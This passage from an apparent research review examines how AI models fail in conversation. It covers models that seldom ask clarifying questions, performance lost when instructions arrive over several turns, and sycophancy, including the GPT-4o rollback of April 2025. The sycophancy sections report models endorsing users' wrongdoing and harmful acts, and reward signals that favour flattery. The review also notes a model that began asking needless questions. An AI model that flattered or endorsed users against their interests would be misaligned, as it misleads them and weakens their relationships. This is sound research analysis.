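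Failing to ask is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But the figures do not show which differences in training produced the spread, and a tool made for asking may encourage questions that an ordinary chat would not. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the session, respectively. By then, a wrong assumption could already have wasted much of the work.

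### Too many questions

Developers can instruct an assistant to ask more questions, but it may not ask them where a person would. In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify ambiguities, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what people said, without overdoing it. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 10.76% to 42.32% of its messages, well above the 27.87% for human supporters. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.16%, but their placement matched that of the human supporters' no better than chance (kappa was slightly below zero).

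The researchers conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Their results support this for clarifying questions, but the instruction worked better for follow-up questions than they suggest. The model asked follow-up questions too often, but its timing improved. Kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, more than half of the way to the 0.36 that pairs of human professionals reached.

Even good clarifying questions may lead users to check an assistant's answer less carefully, because someone who has just explained what she wants may feel that the assistant has understood her. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 180 people, half of whom answered two clarifying questions before each reply.

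Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as finding a flat or buying earbuds. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a choice left to the participant. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to fit it themselves or have someone else do it. Participants who got questions were asked about their preferences in two of the three parts, and the reply followed their answers. Those who got no questions received replies with the options picked at random.

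The researchers prepared all the replies in advance. Each participant saw three, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty reply about the lock might recommend one that the user could fit themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the reply with the list of requirements beside it.

| Outcome | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
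|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Average time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faults named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |

People who had answered questions also felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, although their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and few found them a burden. This suggests that people can value clarifying questions when they experience the whole exchange, even if a rater comparing single replies might not.

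Questions led participants to spend less time on the replies, whether or not the replies contained a fault, which is fairly good evidence that questions made them less careful. There is only weak evidence that questions also made them worse at detecting faults. Their acceptance of correct and faulty replies rose by about the same amount, so they still distinguished between the two about equally well. They named and noticed faults less often, but these differences could be chance.

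Participants were more likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the replies with a fault there and named the fault in 23%. When the fault was in the part it had not asked about, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37%. Once the assistant has asked who will fit the lock and received an answer, people may assume that everything about the installation is settled, including the deadline.

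But the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a reply that fits. If participants had a definite preference on each part, a randomly assembled reply would satisfy all three only one time in eight. After two questions, the chance would be one in two. People who were asked therefore had good reason to accept more replies unchanged, and they did make fewer requests based on personal preference (in 11% of cases, compared with 19%). A faulty paragraph also matched the participant's preference every time if the assistant had asked about it, but only about half the time if it had not. An experiment could isolate the effect of the questions by giving some people equally personalised replies without asking them anything during the conversation.

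Zheng and colleagues also used low-stakes tasks, short replies and only one type of fault. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main study. People choosing a real flat might check more carefully. The results still give developers who train on users' satisfaction reason for caution, because the questions raised both satisfaction and acceptance of faulty replies.

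## Instructions that arrive over several turns

Misunderstandings in chat logs tend to recur, but the logs can't show why. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the difficulty constant by giving models the same tasks with all the details either in one message or spread over several.

### Cutting up an instruction

One task is a school maths problem. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long he needs to have 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues cut the problem into five pieces:

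1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always states the goal. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. After each of the assistant's replies, it reveals at most one more piece, choosing whichever fits the conversation best, so it can answer a clarifying question with the relevant detail. Nobody tells the assistant that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. The assistant gets credit for its best answer, so it has more chances than it does with a single message.

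The experiment used 600 instructions from six tasks. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each one ten times in each setting, although two models skipped the summaries. The table averages their scores, out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
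| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Issuing commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captioning a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising documents with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instruction, so splitting it had removed little information. Most of the drop in performance came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

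The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39%. This is a relative loss, so a model's score over several turns was on average 61% of its score on the original instruction. A figure caption in the 2025 version gives 35%, which appears to be a mistake. The same caption gives 39% in the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). Both versions describe a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match the published task scores.

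### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues used the ten attempts at each instruction to divide the loss into two parts:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Laban and colleagues measured aptitude, roughly a model's best performance on an instruction, and unreliability, the gap between its best and worst performance. When instructions arrived over several turns, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability more than doubled. They conclude that models mainly become less reliable, not less able.

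That conclusion depends partly on how the measures treat pass/fail tasks, which make up four of the six. Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten attempts when it gets the whole problem at once. Its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the problem in six of ten attempts over several turns, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. Any number of successes from two to eight gives the same two scores. The result does show that models can often still reach the right answer, but not that inconsistency is a separate fault from being wrong more often.

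Making the models less random did not solve the problem. At a low temperature setting, a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. Lowering the temperature cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the instructions were complete, but unreliability stayed around 30 when they arrived over several turns. A slight difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

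### Early answers that persist

Laban and colleagues suggest that the assistant fills in missing details with guesses, answers too soon and then builds on its own wrong answer. In one conversation about the calories in some pastries, Llama 3.1 8B replied to the opening message by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the user's question. It later updated details it had made up, then gave the calories for one kind of muffin instead of the total.

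In the programming and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Every model scored higher when it answered late. This is only a correlation, since the problems that models answer early may differ from the others. In the other four tasks, the models usually answered straight away, so the same comparison wasn't possible.

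Answers also got longer as the conversation went on. Final attempts were 20 to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions, depending on the task. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction had arrived in pieces, which suggests they still contained code left over from earlier guesses.

A test with a final reminder gives better evidence that the earlier conversation itself hurts performance. After giving the last piece, the simulated user repeated everything it had said, and the assistant tried once more. The assistant now had the same information as in the single-message test, but its own earlier replies were still in the conversation. Across the four pass-or-fail tasks, the reminder helped both models, but neither did as well as when it got all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o scored 59.1 without the reminder, 76.6 with it and 90.9 with a single message. GPT-4o-mini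 scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4.

Whether a new detail changes the whole answer matters more than the number of turns. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores did not fall, because they could translate each part and add it to the rest. In a separate test on 31 instructions, splitting the details over just two messages made both models much less reliable.

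### Users who never correct the assistant

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. They point out that the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption and just supplies the next detail, which the assistant may take as confirmation of its answer so far. A real user who read that Jay needed 30 snowballs might reply that the answer is wrong and he needs 60.

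Liu and colleagues express the argument as

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

where the sum covers everything the user might mean. The first factor is the model's ability to do a clearly defined task, and the second is its ability to work out which task the user wants. They argue that the second factor fails because users leave things out, so the model falls back on what an average user would want. On this view, larger models and better training alone cannot close the gap.

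This describes the early turns well but not the last. By then the simulated user has normally supplied every detail, and models do well when they receive those details in one message, so they are failing to properly use information they already have. Liu and colleagues also claim that performance drops by a constant 60% or so across models, which looks like a misreading of the 61% of their performance that models retained.

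Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mediator, a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers this request instead of the original conversation. To guide the mediator, they took five problems from each task and paired a failed conversation with a single-message version that had succeeded. Another model compared the pairs and wrote general rules for the mediator to follow.

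| Model | Complete instruction | Several turns | With the mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

These are averages over the four pass-or-fail tasks. The paper reports 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. Giving GPT-4o-mini a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised its score only to 56.5, so forgetting does not seem to be the main problem.

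The mediator's success fits Laban and colleagues' explanation at least as well. One of its rules is to collect the details the user provided while "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples", which removes the assistant's earlier guesses. It also did not need to infer much about what the user meant. In the original experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received the pieces as a list. That is about ten points more than with the mediator, although the two studies' setups differ slightly.

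Liu and colleagues also present the mediator as a way to adapt to individual users, but they tested only one kind of simulated user, and not one who objects to mistakes. Such objections might help the assistant recover, so the criticism of the original experiment remains reasonable. Real users also change their minds, which could make the losses worse.

### Newer models and a possible remedy

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures have different baselines. The article describes the 33% as a comparison with giving all the pieces in one message, while the 39% is a comparison with giving the original instruction. Measured the new way, the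 original drop would have been about 36%. In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score, more than the 38% lost by the much older GPT-4o-mini.

In speech, too, the loss depends on the baseline. *SCB* (2026) tested four commercial voice systems, and they scored 5.0 to 25.3 percentage points lower when the instruction arrived over several turns than when one message contained all the pieces. But GPT-4o Realtime scored higher over several turns (76.6%) than with the original instruction (70.0%).

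*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that five models closed most of the gap between their performance on split and complete instructions after training on their own answers to the complete ones. Supervised fine-tuning taught them not to answer in the earlier turns, and a further training signal improved their final answers. The test had only about 100 instructions per task, but the result is some evidence that better training can solve the problem.

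### Asking at the right time and using the answer

Assistants could avoid many early guesses by asking for missing details, though most seldom do. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) tested whether learning when to ask also leads to correct answers. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards they asked in 68% and 71% of such cases, and they still answered clear questions directly almost as often as before.

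Their final answers improved much less. Even when they had correctly chosen to ask, Llama gave the right answer only 28% of the time and Qwen 18%. Multiplying the two rates shows that Llama handled 19% of ambiguous questions correctly from start to finish, and Qwen 13%.

Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is understanding and using the user's reply. Their measure doesn't quite isolate this, because a model that chooses to ask could still ask the wrong question. The simulated user would then call the question irrelevant and reveal nothing. Some of the failures therefore come from poor questions. The finance problems also required calculations that small models may get wrong anyway.

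Reaching the right answer is also not enough if it takes the user through a long interrogation. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench, which scores the whole conversation. Each opening question has several possible meanings, one of which the simulated user has in mind, and the assistant may ask up to five times before it answers. Its score is

reward = U − C − P

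where U is 1 if the assistant settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise, C is a charge for every token it writes, and P is a penalty for faults such as irrelevant questions or asking again once the meaning is clear. Regret is the reward of a reference program minus the assistant's reward. The program chooses its questions from a list of the details that separate the possible meanings.

| Model | Right meaning | Average questioning turns | Reward | Regret |
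|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 5.23 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Llama used nearly twice as many turns to ask questions. K2-Think V2's very high regret comes mainly from the amount of text it produced. Ta and colleagues chose how heavily to penalize length, and they note that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and found the right meaning only 39% of the time.

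Ta and colleagues also varied the user's behaviour. When users answered vaguely, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed almost twice as many questioning turns and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick kept its success rate at about 77%, even with users who contradicted themselves, but it too needed more turns. RegretBench includes only questions that call for clarification, so it can't show whether a model would ask needless questions of users who had already been clear.

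### The role of preference training

None of these experiments shows that preference training causes models to get lost. Laban and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare any of them before and after preference training. Liu and colleagues argue that RLHF encourages early answers because it rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies, but they did not test this.

Preference training could plausibly reward premature answers, since raters usually judge an early answer before seeing the details that contradict it. Having raters judge the final reply instead might not help, because both candidates may build on the same early guess. A preference for longer replies could add to the problem. Laban and colleagues found that in five of the six tasks, models did worse in conversations where they wrote longer replies, possibly because longer replies contain more assumptions.

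But models may also learn to answer early from web text or from supervised fine-tuning on examples that each contain a single complete request. Researchers could test these explanations by giving instructions split across several turns to copies of one model saved before and after each stage of training, as Shaikh and colleagues did with emotional support conversations.

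## Agreement that users like and that does them harm

Users usually notice that something is wrong when an assistant guesses wrongly or answers too soon. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts or their own interests support, is harder to recognise as a fault because it is pleasant. Most research has measured it as agreement with false statements, but an assistant can also flatter people about their own conduct. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted the user and still taken their side.

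In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy. They measured how often models do it and how it affects people who ask for advice.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. One set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Another contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000, the readers had ruled against the writer. The last set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then labelled the replies, and the researchers calculated

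endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often (the paper's abstract gives an overall figure of 49%). Both increases appear to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, the average model endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests.

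Outside the Reddit posts, the rates leave out many replies that took no clear side. A typical model's rate for harmful acts counts only 1,432 of its replies to 6,560 statements, which implies that it explicitly affirmed about a tenth of the statements, not nearly half. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts that readers had condemned, but 51% is still a high rate of approval for such posts.

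### How the advice affected people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma adapted from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. Half the assistants were sycophantic, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial models did.

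The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after sycophantic advice, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

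The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Sycophantic advice still made participants feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

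Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic assistant. Across the experiments, they rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the tone experiment and the live conversations, they trusted it 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

A neutral, machine-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so developers can't solve the problem just by making an assistant sound less friendly. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

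The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. Nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel confident. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the extra confidence had nothing to do with the merits of anyone's case. The outcomes are intentions measured straight afterwards, so "dependence" in the paper's title means trust and a stated willingness to return, not an observed habit.

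### Why a better reward model would not help

Raters can't fully see many of the failures described so far. Confident wording can hide errors, and raters choose before seeing what a clarifying question would lead to. They might choose differently with more time, better tools or a chance to judge later. Raters can see sycophancy, however, and it raises their opinion of the reply. If the candidate replies differ in how far they take the user's side, a reward model can learn to favour the more flattering ones. A more accurate reward model would reproduce this preference more closely, and collecting more choices from the same people would reinforce it.

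Asking users for their ratings later might help in some cases. In the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built, delaying the customer's rating until after the purchase made the assistant more honest. But if an assistant talks someone out of apologising, that person may never find out what the apology would have achieved.

Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, and each participant used only one kind of assistant instead of choosing between two. Paid raters may also care less about flattery aimed at a stranger. Researchers have to examine the choices in the training data to find out whether they favor agreement.

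### What preference data reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the classic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants of the time backed down easily. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Finally, they used a regression to predict raters' choices from these features.

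Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But with a β of 0.2, fully optimising for a 56% preference would more than triple the odds of the favoured behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user's mistake higher than an unexplained correction 95% of the time, partly because it favored detail. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, but did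 so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so the test measures how well persuasive errors fool people, not how much people like being agreed with.

Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. The assistant repeated users' mistakes less often when the reward model picked the best of several replies, but during reinforcement learning it repeated them more often and gave more biased feedback on users' work. The assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the researchers concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

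More recent studies separate warranted agreement from flattery. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier paper from Cheng's group, compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Comforting someone is often appropriate, so the preference for validation is only weak evidence that raters reward a fault.

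In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets and took into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable reply |
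|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as when the user had stated a fact correctly. That weakens the claim that raters just like flattery. But 59% is not small once training magnifies it, and a reward model trained on cases where agreement was right may learn to favour agreement in general.

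When users made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply in Chatbot Arena won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the more agreeable reply lost more often than it won, by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages, which may explain why they favored agreement more, though the datasets differ in many other ways. The comparison also doesn't adjust for length or other qualities that may accompany agreement.

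An LLM judge can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 good-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

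### Sycophancy before preference training

Most sycophancy may not come from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, measuring whether they abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and showed social sycophancy. On the social measure, taken from *ELEPHANT*, the models scored 41 to 53% before supervised fine-tuning, about 75 to 84% after it and 74 to 88% after preference training. Across the nine comparisons, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

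Comparing saved copies of a model gives better evidence about causes than testing finished products. But the study covers only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of their SFT data came from larger models that had already undergone preference training. Some of the sycophancy in those examples could therefore come from the larger models' preference training, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

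Whatever its origin, sycophancy does not count as captured, because preference training did not reliably reduce it. The clearest improvements were drops of five to six points in how often two of the models abandoned correct answers. If raters had strongly disliked flattery, preference training should have reduced sycophancy much more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used assistant began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

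OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the users' feedback probably increased the sycophancy by favouring agreeable replies.

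Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

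By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when users reacted well.

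The trial with users could not have been a good safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that had become a reward. A model that had learned to please users would naturally do well. But OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from users' feedback, because it is an early assessment by the company responsible and includes no experiment that removes one change at a time. OpenAI also says that its main reward signal restrained sycophancy, which suggests that reward signals can do so, but it doesn't explain what that signal consisted of.

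### Support and the problem of judging it

Some replies that researchers count as sycophantic may be what users need. A person describing a painful argument may benefit from hearing that her feelings make sense before she hears that she was unfair. *ELEPHANT* counts any such acknowledgment towards its validation score. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, reports that this score flags warm replies even when they reach the right conclusion. Replies written to be as cold as possible pass *ELEPHANT*, though most fail the rival test's measure of suitable support.

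This is a good objection to scoring warmth as a fault, but it is weaker against the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which varied the reply's tone separately from whether it approved of what the user had done. Only approval changed people's judgments. An assistant can therefore be kind to someone who is in the wrong without telling them they are right.

The Reddit verdicts are also a debatable standard, because the forum's readers hear one side of a story and share the norms of a particular community. Cheng and colleagues say their results held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead, but those judges could also have been wrong about a conflict they had only read about.

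Another test in *ELEPHANT* depends less on the verdicts. It gives the model the same conflict twice, once from each person's point of view, and asks each time whether the writer is at fault. A model that clears both people seems to be siding with whoever is writing. The test isn't conclusive, because two people can have a conflict without either being at fault, and the model has to answer yes or no.

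### Sycophancy in later assistants

Some independent evidence suggests that OpenAI's models have improved. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study in which a language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. The average intensity of overt praise and sycophancy in ChatGPT fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. But other forms of sycophancy, which are harder to notice than overt praise, remain common.

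Klem and Peters tested four chatbots on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on 1,000 conflicts told from both sides. They sent the same messages through the consumer website and the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. The table combines the chatbots' scores for validation, indirectness, accepting the user's framing and siding with both parties.

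| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Through the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on their public websites than through the API. Companies add their own instructions and other features to the websites, but Klem and Peters could not tell which of these caused the difference. Whether the website or the API was more sycophantic also depended on the behaviour tested. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and in 43% on its website. Tests that use only the API, as most do, can therefore misrepresent what users experience.

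These rates are not comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because most of the combined score measures validation, softened criticism and acceptance of the user's framing rather than outright approval. Some of the replies counted in that score may also be good, for the reasons given above. The rates do show that major assistants still had these behaviours a year after the rollback.

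Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. Across 14 models, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% of replies. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the message made every model more sycophantic, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were apparently adapting to the user.

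The profiles were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the messages to tempt models into agreeing, so the rates do not measure how often real users encounter the problem. But the lowest scores show that a model can almost entirely avoid unwarranted agreement on a demanding test. The effect of profiles also shows that an assistant may become more sycophantic as it learns about its user. OpenAI had similarly reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse.

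## Training on how users react

Raters usually judge a reply before anyone has tried to use it. The user's next message can show how the reply turned out, for example that the assistant had misunderstood the request, so it could expose failures that comparisons of single replies miss. Chat services already hold huge numbers of these messages, and developers can train on them without paying raters. But users write to get something from the assistant, not to grade it, so developers have to decide what each reaction implies about the reply.

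### Choosing replies by the response they draw

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several simple user reactions as signs of a good message. They used 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot and as many from its users, sent from August 2022 to January 2023. They labelled each BlenderBot message good or bad by one property of the user's next message, such as whether it had at least 20 words. They then trained a small model to predict that label from the conversation so far. To produce a new reply, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates, and the small model picked the one most likely to draw the desired reaction. BlenderBot itself received no further training.

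Crowdworkers compared these replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 also checked 200 replies of each kind for several behaviours, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Reaction sought | Net preference (points) | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
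|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

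Seeking any reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provoking people keeps them writing. Seeking joyful reactions halved the share of controversial messages and made unfriendly ones less common.

Pang and colleagues attribute the first result to optimising for longer conversations. However, they had to drop the signals that measured the rest of the conversation because the small model could not predict them well enough, and the signals they kept concern only the next message. The evidence of harm is also weaker than the evidence of improvement. Among 200 replies, a rise from 34 controversial ones to 49 is borderline, and a rise from 18 unfriendly ones to 25 could easily be chance. The fall from 34 controversial replies to 17 is harder to attribute to chance.

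A joyful reaction is also a risky target because flattery can produce one, and the study did not measure sycophancy. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

All the signals made BlenderBot seek information more often, which preference training tends not to do. But the extra questions were not necessarily useful, since off-topic requests for information rose from 3% of replies to 8% with three of the signals. Part of the overall increase was also unrelated to users' reactions, because just picking the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability raised the share of information-seeking replies to 43%.

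Training with simulated users can have a similar side effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks in which simulated users held back some details. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers penalised needless follow-up questions and asking for clarification instead of answering, which reduced both. The penalty on asking for clarification could also discourage questions that users need.

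### Following the course of a conversation

Instead of looking at one reaction, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, predicted satisfaction from the course of a whole conversation. Their method, TRACE, turns each message into an embedding and measures the distance between two embeddings a and b as

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In the table, U_i is the user's message in round i, M_i is the assistant's reply, T_i is the i-th message from either of them, and G is the goal the user wrote down for the conversation.

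| Feature | Formula | What a high value suggests |
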